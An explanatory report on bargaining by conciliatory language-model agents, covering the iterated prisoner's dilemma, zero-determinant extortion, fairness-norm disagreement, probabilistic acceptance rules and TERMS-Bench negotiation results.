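# How conciliatory language agents fare against unfamiliar and exploitative bargaining partners

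## Bargaining, concession and the partners an agent may meet

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from a deal but disagree about its terms either settle those terms or walk away. People bargain over wages, house prices, contracts and treaties. Companies have begun to give some of this work to agents built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to read messages and write replies. These agents can also make or accept offers when the surrounding software allows it. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, list contract negotiation, trade coordination and online commerce among current uses.

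Some language agents are conciliatory, meaning they tend to make concessions to reach agreement and avoid conflict. A concession is a move from one's last offer towards what the other side wants. Two conciliatory agents should have little trouble closing a deal with each other, but trouble is more likely when one of them bargains with a partner that is not conciliatory.

### One sale, worked through

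A woman selling a used bicycle will take no less than $200 for it, and a man who wants it will pay no more than $300. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Any price between $200 and $300 leaves both people better off than no sale, and negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the seller's limit as *s* and the buyer's as *b*. The surplus, the total gain from a deal, is *b* − *s*, here $100. At a price *p* the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. If they agree on $260, the seller gains $60 and the buyer gains $40, so their surplus shares are 60% and 40%. If the talks fail, both get zero. A price outside the zone leaves one of them with a loss. At $310, the buyer pays $10 more than the bicycle is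 worth to him and should have refused.

Suppose she opens at $340 and he answers with $210. She comes down by $40 a round while he goes up by $5, so after two more rounds she is at $260 and he is at $220. Her next step takes her to $220, and they have a deal. She has conceded $120 and he has conceded $10. She has kept within her limit and is better off than with no sale, so a simple count of deals would include this as a success, even though she gets only 20% of the surplus.

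What each side gets if talks fail also matters, and it need not be zero. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls this pair of payoffs the *disagreement point*. It also sets out the best-known rule for dividing a surplus, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. For the bicycle, that means maximising (300 − *p*)(*p* − 200), which gives a price of $250. If a shop down the road sells the same model for $260, the buyer will no longer pay more than that here, so the zone shrinks to $200–$260 and the rule gives $230. The buyer saves $20 without bargaining any better, because he has a better alternative if talks fail.

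Only someone who knows both limits can see all of this. In the setting Bergemann and colleagues study, neither party knows the other's limit or whether a zone exists. If the seller's limit had been $320, every price would have hurt at least one of them and the right outcome would have been no sale, so a tendency to reach agreement would have been a liability.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

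Much of the evidence on how language agents treat unfamiliar partners comes from a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

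A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, receiving 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

When the game is repeated, cooperation can hold because a player can answer a defection in a later round. This requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they know, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. To find good strategies for the repeated (or "iterated") game, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a computer tournament. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won, and it won again in a larger second tournament whose entrants all knew the result of the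 first.

Tit-for-tat is the standard example of reciprocity, which means cooperating with partners who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not. The table shows the total over ten rounds for the strategy in each row against the partner in each column, calculated from the payoffs above.

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
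| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat falls behind only in the first round. Axelrod stresses that it never scores more than its partner and does well by drawing cooperation out of others. Partners have reason to cooperate, since ten rounds of defecting against it earn them 14 points and ten rounds of cooperating earn 30. Axelrod credits its success to avoiding unnecessary conflict, responding at once to an unprovoked defection, forgiving afterwards, and behaving clearly enough for the other player to recognise its pattern and adapt.

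The same payoffs determine how likely another round must be for steady cooperation to be a partner's better choice. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and then 0, while steady cooperation earns 3 and 3. If another round follows with probability *w*, steady cooperation is better when 3 + 3*w* > 5, or when *w* is above two thirds. Defecting for good is worse than steady cooperation once *w* passes one half. Below two thirds, a self-interested partner has reason to defect at least once.

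### What the game leaves out

The prisoner's dilemma has one cooperative outcome, which both players can identify, but the bicycle sale has a range of them. It is unclear whether a buyer who holds out for $230 is defecting or bargaining, so tit-for-tat has no clear move to copy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) isolates this difficulty in a game where two players earn something only if they pick the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 and 2. The first has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off player. Under the Nash rule, the players would toss a coin between the two. Each choice follows from a respectable principle, so two agents can both get nothing because they hold to different principles, even if neither is greedy.

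In the dilemma, both players also know the payoffs and can see a defection as soon as the round ends. In bargaining, a seller has no direct way to check whether a buyer's stated limit of $220 is true. Qian and colleagues cite a classic theorem that, when valuations are private, no procedure for decentralised bargaining can guarantee both that the parties realise every available gain and that none of them profits from misrepresenting their values. Some deals therefore fail because valuations are private, so a failed deal is not necessarily the negotiator's fault.

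Axelrod writes that players of the iterated prisoner's dilemma need no words, "because their deeds speak for them". Bargainers, however, make claims, promises, threats and pleas, and a language model takes these in as text alongside the offers. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, designed a game called Trust-and-Split to include this kind of communication. Two agents divide coins that are worth more to one of them than to the other. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands together determine who values the coins more. Each agent sends the other a single message, which can be a lie, and then both propose a split. Both hands become public after the split, so a lie in one round can have consequences in the next.

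These gaps limit what a result from the dilemma can establish. It can show whether an agent punishes an obvious defection, but not whether the agent would notice that it has conceded $120 to a buyer who has conceded $10, because no single step in that exchange looks like a defection.

### How a language model becomes conciliatory

The easiest way to make an agent conciliatory is through its prompt, the written instructions a model receives before it starts, which whoever deploys the agent can rewrite in a minute. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) assigns agents personality traits, including high or low agreeableness, and has them negotiate over a refund. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) assigns personas in a buying-and-selling game, including one that remains considerate of its counterpart even under stress.

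Training on examples changes the model itself. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and adjust the model until it reproduces them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applies this method to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. The researchers calculated the best choices for two kinds of player and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 examples of each. One kind cares only about its own payoff. The other also gives weight to a moral question, roughly how things would go if both players acted as it does. The same technique would instil a habit of yielding if the examples showed yielding.

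Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of a model's actions with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. Over many repetitions, the model drifts towards whatever behaviour the reward favours, whether or not its designers foresaw it. A reward that counts the partner's payoff as well as the agent's own can therefore produce a conciliatory agent. Piche and colleagues use the simplest version, in which each agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs. In the bicycle example, the seller's reward is (300 − *p*) + (*p* − 200), which equals 100 at every price in the zone. She is rewarded for closing the deal, but the reward is the same at $201 as at $290.

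Finally, an agent may become conciliatory without anyone deciding how it should bargain. Developers tune general-purpose models to be helpful and pleasant to their users, and the effects of this training may carry over to negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues attribute part of general models' weakness at bargaining to training objectives that reward fluency and agreeableness. An everyday example is *Project Vend*, in which Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic later listed indiscriminate discounts and too many free items among the obvious problems of that first phase. Nobody had set out to build a soft negotiator, though the shop was not a controlled experiment and the discounts could have had other causes.

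### The partners

A deployed agent will meet partners that its developers did not choose. Researchers simulate this by testing the agent with held-out partners, which it never met in training.

A scripted partner follows a fixed rule, which can be as short as "always defect" or can be a small simulation. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a buyer or seller with a hidden reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed probabilistic rules use these to generate the partner's offers. In some versions the partner's language gives a fair clue to its stance, and in others it gives almost none. The agent's difficulty is inferring the partner type, meaning the kind of strategy the partner follows, from a handful of moves.

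A hardball negotiator makes extreme demands, concedes little, or uses threats and pressure. It may be a person, a script or a model instructed to bargain this way. One persona in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* opens with a high anchor or pushes the other side to concede quickly. Since reservation values are private, the agent cannot easily tell a partner who has no room to concede from one who is pretending to have none.

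A trained exploiter is a model trained to maximise its own payoff against one fixed agent. Piche and colleagues make exploiters by freezing an agent and using reinforcement learning to train a second model that plays against it repeatedly. This gives a practical way to measure exploitability, which is how much a partner can gain at an agent's expense by choosing its strategy against that agent. An exploiter might learn extortion, a strategy that keeps most of the gain while making concession the other side's best reply. Exploiters are hard to prepare for because their training can find weaknesses that no tester thought to write a test for.

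Bargaining with models from other families raises the problem seen in the 4-and-1 game. Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and then release those systems without consulting each other. Play between independently trained or different agents is called cross-play. A partner in cross-play may be willing to make a deal but insist on a different idea of a fair split.

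In self-play, an agent bargains with copies of itself, so both sides share the same habits. This looks like the easy case, but a habit may work only because the other side has it too.

### Two ways to fail

A conciliatory agent can fail by letting others exploit it. The partner takes most of the surplus and keeps doing so because nothing the agent does deters it. In the dilemma, the extreme case is an agent that always cooperates and earns 0 over ten rounds against a partner that always defects. In the sale, the extreme cases are the woman who ends at $220 and an agent that accepts a deal beyond its own limit to avoid leaving without one.

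The opposite failure is aggression, which here means treating fair partners as exploiters. An aggressive agent defects on a partner who has cooperated, or opens with an extreme demand and will not move. Punishing a defector does not count as aggression, since reciprocity requires it. A seller who never goes below $290 will never get a bad price, but she will lose every buyer whose limit is $280, and with each of them a gain of up to $80.

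A test that looks for only one of these failures will reward the other. If a tester pairs agents only with constant defectors, always defecting earns 10 over ten rounds, tit-for-tat earns 9 and always cooperating earns 0, so the most aggressive strategy wins. If the tester pairs agents only with copies of themselves, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn 30, so the test cannot distinguish an agent that can protect itself from one that cannot. If the partners are all constant cooperators, always defecting wins again, with 50. No single column of the table shows which strategy one would want to deploy, so a useful test needs several kinds of partner and has to record what both the agent and its partner earned.

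Bargaining over a price adds cases where the right outcome is no deal. An agent that accepts every offer will have a perfect deal rate, so Zhang and colleagues score agreement separately for bargains where some price is acceptable to both sides and bargains where no such price exists.

Even a good test may not find an agent that avoids both failures entirely. Stastny and colleagues argue that agents face a basic trade-off between resisting exploitation and cooperating reliably. An agent that will accept any of several reasonable splits of a surplus can reach agreement with more partners, but a partner that knows this can hold out for the split that suits it best.

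## Why an agent that accommodates every partner can be exploited

Exploitation by a constant defector is easy to see in an agent's score, because the agent ends up with nothing. A more careful exploiter leaves the agent a small gain each time it yields. Yielding then earns the agent more than resisting, so a developer who checked only whether the agent was playing its best response would find no problem.

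### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. One family of them enforces

*x* − 1 = χ(*y* − 1)

Here *x* is the extorter's average score per round, *y* is its partner's, and 1 is what each gets when both defect under Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. When χ is 3, the extorter earns three points above 1 for every point its partner earns above 1.

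The extorter needs to remember only the last round. It has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. For an extortion factor of 3, Press and Dyson give 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The table shows these in twenty-sixths, which makes the pattern easier to see.

| Last round | Extorter got | Partner got | Extorter's gain over 1, minus 3 × partner's gain over 1 | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
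|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column generates the fifth. If the extorter cooperated last round, take 26/26 and add the fourth column over 26. If it defected, start from zero and do the same. So the expected change in the extorter's cooperation from one round to the next is always the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game those changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. The fourth column must therefore average zero as well, which is the relation above with χ = 3. The argument makes no assumption about how the partner plays. (Press and Dyson get there through the determinant of a matrix, so these strategies go by the name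 "zero-determinant".)

The partner does control where on that line the two scores land. Against a partner that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 out of every 11 rounds. Both get 3 in those rounds. In the other 4, the partner gets 0 and the extorter gets 5. The partner therefore averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extorter averages 41/11, or about 3.73. The other rows of the next table follow from the same four probabilities.

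| Partner's play | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random in two rounds out of three | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Cooperates at random in half the rounds | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time, even though the extorter then earns nearly twice as much. Tit-for-tat does poorly here because it keeps the two players' average payoffs equal, and the extorter's strategy allows equal averages only when both are 1.

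The extorter cannot raise its factor without limit, because the partner's reason to cooperate disappears as its best score approaches 1. At a factor of 5, the extorter's best score is 3.94 and the partner's is 1.59. As the factor grows, these scores approach 4.33 and 1. At a factor of 1 the relation is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

A longer memory does not help the partner either. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who remembers only one round, a player with a longer memory does no better than some player who also remembers only one round. An agent that can reread the whole history of the game therefore has payoffs on the same line as one that cannot.

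They also simulated a partner that does not account for extortion and changes its play in small steps that raise its own score. In ten runs against an extortion factor of 5, and in many more, the partner always ended up giving the extorter its maximum score. They did not prove that this must happen, but it suggests that training an agent on its own payoff against a fixed extorter would teach it to give in. An agent whose reward is the sum of both payoffs has even more reason to give in, since fully cooperating with the extorter yields a total of 5.64 a round and refusing yields 2.

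### What the partner gains by refusing

If the partner defects in every round, both players' scores drop to 1, so the partner loses 0.91 a round and the extorter loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

Refusing an extorter's terms benefits the partner only if the extorter changes its strategy in response. Suppose that after ten rounds of refusal the extorter gives up and plays fairly, so that each side gets 3 points per round. The partner has lost about 9 points by refusing, but it now earns 1.09 more per round than it would have by yielding, so it recovers the loss within nine rounds. If the extorter has instead set its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, a partner that keeps refusing loses 0.91 points per round for as long as the game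 lasts. The partner cannot tell at the start which kind of extorter it faces.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games in which people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with an average above the mutual-cooperation payoff. A plausible explanation is that people stop punishing when they believe it will not change the other player's behaviour. Language agents will often bargain with programs too, but some of those programs will adapt, so knowing that a partner is a machine is not a good enough reason to yield.

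Extorters do badly against each other. If both players enforce a factor of 3, both must score 1. An extorter could avoid this by recognising other extorters and treating them differently, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) predicts that this advantage would be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. This is reassuring for populations in which bad strategies die out, but less so for a single company whose agent meets an extorter.

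The second table shows a better reply than either yielding or refusing outright, which is to cooperate in slightly less than two thirds of rounds. This holds the extorter just below the 3 it could have had from fair play, while the agent still gets almost 1.67, well above the 1 it would get from refusing. An extorter that can adjust its factor then has a reason to lower it, and the agent gives up only about 0.24 a round compared with yielding. Cooperating at random two thirds of the time would treat an honest partner badly, though, so the agent first has to work out that it faces an extorter.

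### Two fair-minded agents and no deal

An agent that refuses whatever it considers unfair will also refuse some partners who are trying to be fair. Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent must sign one of two draft contracts. The buyer's draft is worth 4 to the buyer and 2 to the supplier, and the supplier's draft is worth 2 to the buyer and 4 to the supplier. If each agent insists on its own draft, they sign neither and both get 0. Each could defend its draft on some ground and see the other as the obstacle.

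This version is easy to solve because it is symmetric. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial principle recommends tossing a coin that both sides can see, which gives each 3 on average. Asymmetric games, like the 4-and-1 game, are harder because different principles favour different options. Some demands are still plainly unreasonable. If one option paid 15 and 10 and the other paid 1 and 11, no impartial principle would favour the second, and an agent could refuse it without worrying that it had misjudged a fair partner.

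Stastny and colleagues trained small neural-network agents (not language models) in four games to see how much damage such disagreements do. Two games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, had one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players on a grid earn 1 for any coin they pick up and lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The other two games were asymmetric bargaining games, a repeated 4-and-1 game and a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. In the new version, players can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin". Always sharing the cooperation coins gives the highest total, while an egalitarian principle would let the less favoured player sometimes take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

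They used two training methods. Opponent shaping takes into account how an agent's actions change what its partner learns. The other method extends tit-for-tat to more complicated games by training a cooperative policy, based on a chosen principle of fairness, and a separate punishment policy. The agent switches to punishment when it detects that its partner has stopped cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, cooperation typically survived cross-play. In the bargaining games, it weakened a little when both agents had learned the same principle and fell sharply when they had learned different ones. In the repeated 4-and-1 game, the tit-for-tat agents did not register each other's choices as defection, but they had no way to respond and kept failing to match. In the bargaining Coin Game, the agents classified some of each other's moves as defection and punished them,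 even though those moves served an impartial principle of fairness.

### The cost of being flexible

Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow more than one norm depending on what has happened so far. They define a norm as a rule for how to behave, how to recognise a violation and how to punish it. Their tit-for-tat agent has a set of acceptable fairness principles and starts by playing one of them. If the other agent seems to be following a different principle from the set, the agent picks again from the set at random. It punishes only if the other agent's behaviour fits none of the principles. Checking for disagreement first keeps the agent from punishing a partner who merely has a different idea of what is fair.

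In the repeated 4-and-1 game, this let the two agents coordinate unless their sets had no principles in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, results improved significantly when even one of the two agents was adaptive.

The adaptive agent is at a disadvantage when its partner will not adapt, because it always ends up with the partner's choice. The two draft contracts illustrate the incentives, assuming two flexible agents sign each draft half the time. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the partner's.

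| | Partner holds firm | Partner is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds firm | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Agent is flexible | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Against a firm partner, the agent earns 2 by being flexible and 0 by being firm, so it should be flexible. But the partner also sees that it earns 4 by holding firm against this agent and 3 by being flexible. If a fraction *f* of all partners are firm and the rest are flexible, a flexible agent averages 3(1 − *f*) + 2*f* and a firm one averages 4(1 − *f*). Flexibility earns more only when over a third of partners are firm, so a population of flexible agents gives newcomers a reason to be firm.

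Stastny and colleagues also give a general result for norms that are equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by leaving the norm while the other side keeps to it. If two agents follow different norms of this kind, neither can get more than it would under the settlement it likes less, which is 2 each in the contract case. This is because if the buyer's agent could get more than 2 against a supplier that plays its half of the supplier's draft, the buyer's agent would gain by abandoning its own half of that draft, and the draft would not be an equilibrium.

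Even 2 each is optimistic, because reaching it requires some way of coordinating. Agents that follow their norm until the first deviation and then punish forever can do much worse. An agent that reliably does better than the bound against many kinds of partner is no longer in equilibrium, so some partner can gain by exploiting it. Because the trade-off between resisting exploitation and reliably cooperating follows from this bound, better training would not remove it.

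### Accepting an unfair offer only some of the time

In the LessWrong forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for a response between full acceptance and full refusal. He uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. A partner might offer to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would then get 9 and the partner 14. Yudkowsky says the agent should refuse, because a partner who knew the agent would accept would never offer anything else.

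Suppose the partner sincerely considers 11 for the agent and 13 for itself to be fair. Accepting that would reward partners for shifting their idea of fairness in their own favour. But the agent can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the partner. The partner then gains nothing by its demand, because it gets less than the 12 it would have had from the agent's fair split, and both sides still get more than 8. The agent should therefore accept an unfair deal only if the partner also does worse than it would under the fair one. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalises this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

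In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each player should settle what the *other* player gets. In the example this gives 11 to the agent and 12 to the partner, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter objected that the partner would then get 12 however it treated the agent. Such a partner has no incentive to be reasonable, and if it had even a slight taste for harming others, it would harm the agent. A small penalty for each unfair step fixes this with only a small loss in payoff, which is a good reason to prefer Yudkowsky's version.

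Many bargains offer only a yes or a no, with no outcome like 10 and 11. The 2013 post does not discuss chance, but a later version of the idea, also Yudkowsky's, uses chance to create such an outcome. Suppose two sides divide 10, the fair share is 5 each, and the partner demands 6. If the agent accepts with probability *p*, the partner expects 6*p*, which is less than 5 if *p* is below 5/6. So the agent accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, and the partner would have done better to ask for 5. The table gives the limiting values for larger demands, and in practice the agent would accept slightly less often than these.

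| Partner demands | Agent accepts just under | Partner expects just under | Agent expects about | Deals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | 5 | 5 | none |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1 in 6 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2 in 7 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3 in 8 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4 in 9 |

People do something similar without calculating. According to *ultimatum game*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, people offered a share of $10 almost always accept $5 and are more likely to reject an offer the further it falls below that. Most proposers (85%) offer at least $4, although the textbook argument holds that responders should accept $1 because a dollar is more than nothing.

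Against a partner that sincerely demands 6 and will never change, the rule earns the agent 3.33, while accepting every time would earn 4. The rule does better against partners that adjust their demands to the agent. They would demand 9 from an agent that accepts everything, leaving it 1, but only 5 from an agent that follows the rule, leaving it 5. If a fraction *a* of partners adjust and the rest sincerely demand 6, the rule averages 5*a* + 3.33(1 − *a*) and full acceptance averages *a* + 4(1 − *a*). The rule is better once more than one partner in seven adjusts.

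When the rule is applied to the draft contracts, the agent signs the other side's draft slightly less than three times in four. A firm partner then gets just under 3 on average, no more than it would have got by being flexible, and the agent gets about 1.5. A fully flexible agent would get 2 from the same partner.

### What the rule needs to know

The probability 5/6 depends on two numbers, the partner's gain from a fair deal and its gain from the deal it demands. Both are common knowledge in the game, but the seller of the bicycle has to estimate them. Her limit is $200 and she believes the buyer's is $300, so she considers $250 fair. He offers $230 and refuses to go higher. By her estimate, he would gain $70 at that price and $50 at the fair one, so she should accept just under 50/70 of the time, or about 71%.

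If his real limit is $400, the fair price is $300 and would give him $100. His offer of $230 would give him $170, and she accepts it 71% of the time, so he gains $121 on average, which is more than the fair price would give him. If his real limit is $250, the fair price is $225 and he has offered her more than a fair share, but she still rejects the offer 29% of the time. Because all three buyers make the same offer, a buyer with a high limit gains by passing for one with a low limit, and the rule alone cannot prevent this.

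The partner's alternatives also matter. In Yudkowsky's example, offering a paperclip buyer half the quantity at a less fair price does not deter him if he can get the same offer next door and end up with all the paperclips he wanted. The agent has to measure the partner's gains relative to what the partner would get elsewhere, which the agent may not know.

Refusal also has to be final. Suppose the partner demands 9, then asks for 5 if the agent refuses. If the agent accepts the first demand with probability 5/9, the partner expects 5 from that demand and 2.22 from the second, for a total of 7.22, which leaves the agent 2.78. The agent can prevent this by declining to reopen talks, but then it will also turn away an honest partner that returns with a better offer after learning something new. This seriously limits the rule's use in price negotiations, where people ordinarily haggle through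 successive offers.

Finally, deterrence works only on partners that know the agent's policy or can learn it. A partner that meets the agent once and knows nothing about it will make its demand anyway, and if the agent refuses, both sides just lose the deal. But when a company runs thousands of copies of one agent, partners who deal with the copies repeatedly can learn how they respond, so refusals can deter them.

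### Which losses better information would prevent

Some deals would still be lost even if the agent knew every payoff. It can make unfair demands unprofitable only by sometimes refusing them, and some of those refusals fall on partners that sincerely disagree about what is fair. Verifying sincerity and yielding only to honest partners would not solve this, because companies would then have a reason to train their agents to sincerely hold that, for example, 6 out of 10 is fair. The loss could be removed if the agents' developers agreed on a principle before the agents met, or if the situation were symmetric and both agents could see the same coin flip.

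Other losses come from things the agent fails to observe, such as the partner's limit, its alternatives, whether an odd move reflects a different norm or a defection, and whether the partner will respond to refusal. Observing the partner for longer can help, but Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that observation has limits even when the partner shares the agent's goal.

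In their simplest example, Alice chooses between two actions without knowing which of two partners she has. One partner gives her 2 a round as long as she always plays the first action. If she ever plays the second, he switches for good to a safe action that gives her 1. The other partner does the same with the actions reversed. Whichever action she plays first, one of the two possible partners would switch for good. Earning 2 with one therefore means earning 1 with the other, and the best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5, by picking an action at random and always playing it. A seller deciding whether to refuse a low first offer may be in a similar position if one buyer would raise his offer after a refusal and another would walk out.

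Loftin and Oliehoek also consider more forgiving partners, whom Alice can never permanently offend, in the sense that any fixed action she commits to will eventually earn her the same amount whatever she did earlier. They prove that in some games no learning method is guaranteed to do as well against every such partner as the best fixed action would have. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall can be close to one half in large games.

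Alice can need a long time to learn how a partner will respond to her. Suppose he always plays the best reply to the record of her past actions. If she has played one action for 100 rounds, she must play the other for more than 100 before he follows. If she tries it for only 50, she earns nothing and may wrongly conclude that it does not work. A partner can keep lengthening this delay so that she never learns what any choice would earn in the long run.

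If there is a fixed limit on how long a partner takes to settle, earlier algorithms can guarantee that Alice does as well as her best fixed strategy, but only in the long run. A language agent negotiating a price may exchange only a dozen messages with a partner before they agree or give up, so it has to learn much of what it knows about that kind of partner before the conversation starts.

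## How readily language models concede, and how it is measured

Most language models have had no training in bargaining, but they still have habits when they negotiate. To test whether those habits are conciliatory, researchers mostly use four measures of concession, and an agent can do well on any one of them while bargaining badly.

### Four measures

The agreement rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal, rewards an agent for giving everything away.

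The surplus share corrects for this. Researchers can average it over the deals an agent closed, or over every bargain where a deal was possible, counting failed talks as zero. The second average equals the first multiplied by the agreement rate for those bargains. Suppose one agent closes 100 sales out of 100 and captures 20% of the surplus each time, while another closes 50 out of 100 and captures 40%. Both average 20% over all their bargains, but the first is too soft and the second walks away too often. A developer would want to change them in opposite directions, but couldn't tell from this average alone which agent had which problem.

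The other two numbers come from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. One is the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and the other is the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected.

| Strategy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% |
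| Toss a coin each round | 50% | 50% |

In the first column, tit-for-tat looks the same as an agent that anyone can exploit, and in the second it looks the same as an agent that never cooperates, so readers need both columns to tell the three apart. The overall cooperation rate is a worse measure than either column because it depends on which partners the agent meets.

Haggling has no clear defections to count, so the evidence is split between studies of negotiation and studies of matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The two groups seldom cover the same models under the same conditions.

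### TERMS-Bench

When two language models bargain with each other, a good result for one may mean that it is strong or that the other is weak. Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in TERMS-Bench by writing the rules for its simulated partners. They tested 13 language models on it.

Each round, the partner accepts the agent's offer, walks away or makes a new offer. A new offer moves a fraction of the way from the partner's last offer to its reservation value. The fraction is larger if the partner is in a hurry or conciliatory and smaller if it is aggressive. The formula also subtracts a term for how much the agent has conceded, with a weight that varies between partners, so a generous move by the agent can make the partner's next move smaller. A separate model, GPT-5.2, puts the partner's decision into words but does not influence it.

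The partners come in six families, and the agent does not know which one it has met.

| Family | What mainly drives its offers | Its language |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its own hidden limit, urgency and stance | Gives real clues to its stance |
| Taciturn | Its own hidden limit, urgency and stance | Gives few clues |
| Expressive | What the agent has recently done | Gives real clues to its stance |
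| Strategic | What the agent has recently done | Gives few clues |
| Stochastic | Noisy prices | Gives weak clues |
| Adversarial | Hardball rules and a mostly aggressive stance | Applies pressure |

Each family appears in three regimes. In the first, the buyer's and seller's limits overlap. In the second, they overlap and the partner is under more time pressure. In the third, they do not overlap, so the right result is no deal. Each agent plays 100 episodes for each combination of family and regime, or 1,800 in total, half as the buyer and half as the seller. All agents face the same set of episodes.

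Zhang and colleagues also ran three rules that use no language model. With each offer, a rule concedes a fixed share (1%, 10% or 30%) of the remaining distance between its last price and its reservation value. After *n* offers that each concede a fraction *c*, (1 − *c*)ⁿ of the original distance remains. The table applies this formula to the bicycle seller, who opens at $340, has a limit of $200 and faces a buyer who never moves.

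| Rule | Distance given up after five further offers | Her price by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each time | 5% | $333 |
| 10% each time | 41% | $283 |
| 30% each time | 83% | $224 |

The 1% seller is still asking for more than the buyer's $300 limit, while the 30% seller has given up most of the possible gain to a buyer who has conceded nothing.

The benchmark results for these rules and for seven of the 13 models are as follows.

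| Agent | Agreement rate where a deal was possible | Surplus share in closed deals | Surplus share with failed talks as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
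| Concede 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Concede 10% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Concede 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

Doubao and the 30% rule reach agreement equally often, but Doubao captures 14 points more of the surplus. GLM-5.1 gets the best terms in the deals it closes, but it loses about one feasible deal in 20 and so ranks just behind Claude Opus 4.6 overall.

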